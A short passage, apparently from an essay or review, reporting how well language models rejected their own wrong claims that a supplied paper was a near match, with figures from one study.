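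More recent systems seem better at recognising their own mistakes. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems checked their own 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match. They rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Deleting every rejected claim before presenting the rest would have reduced the share of wrong claims from 68% to 36% (5 of 14), but would also have removed 3 correct claims.
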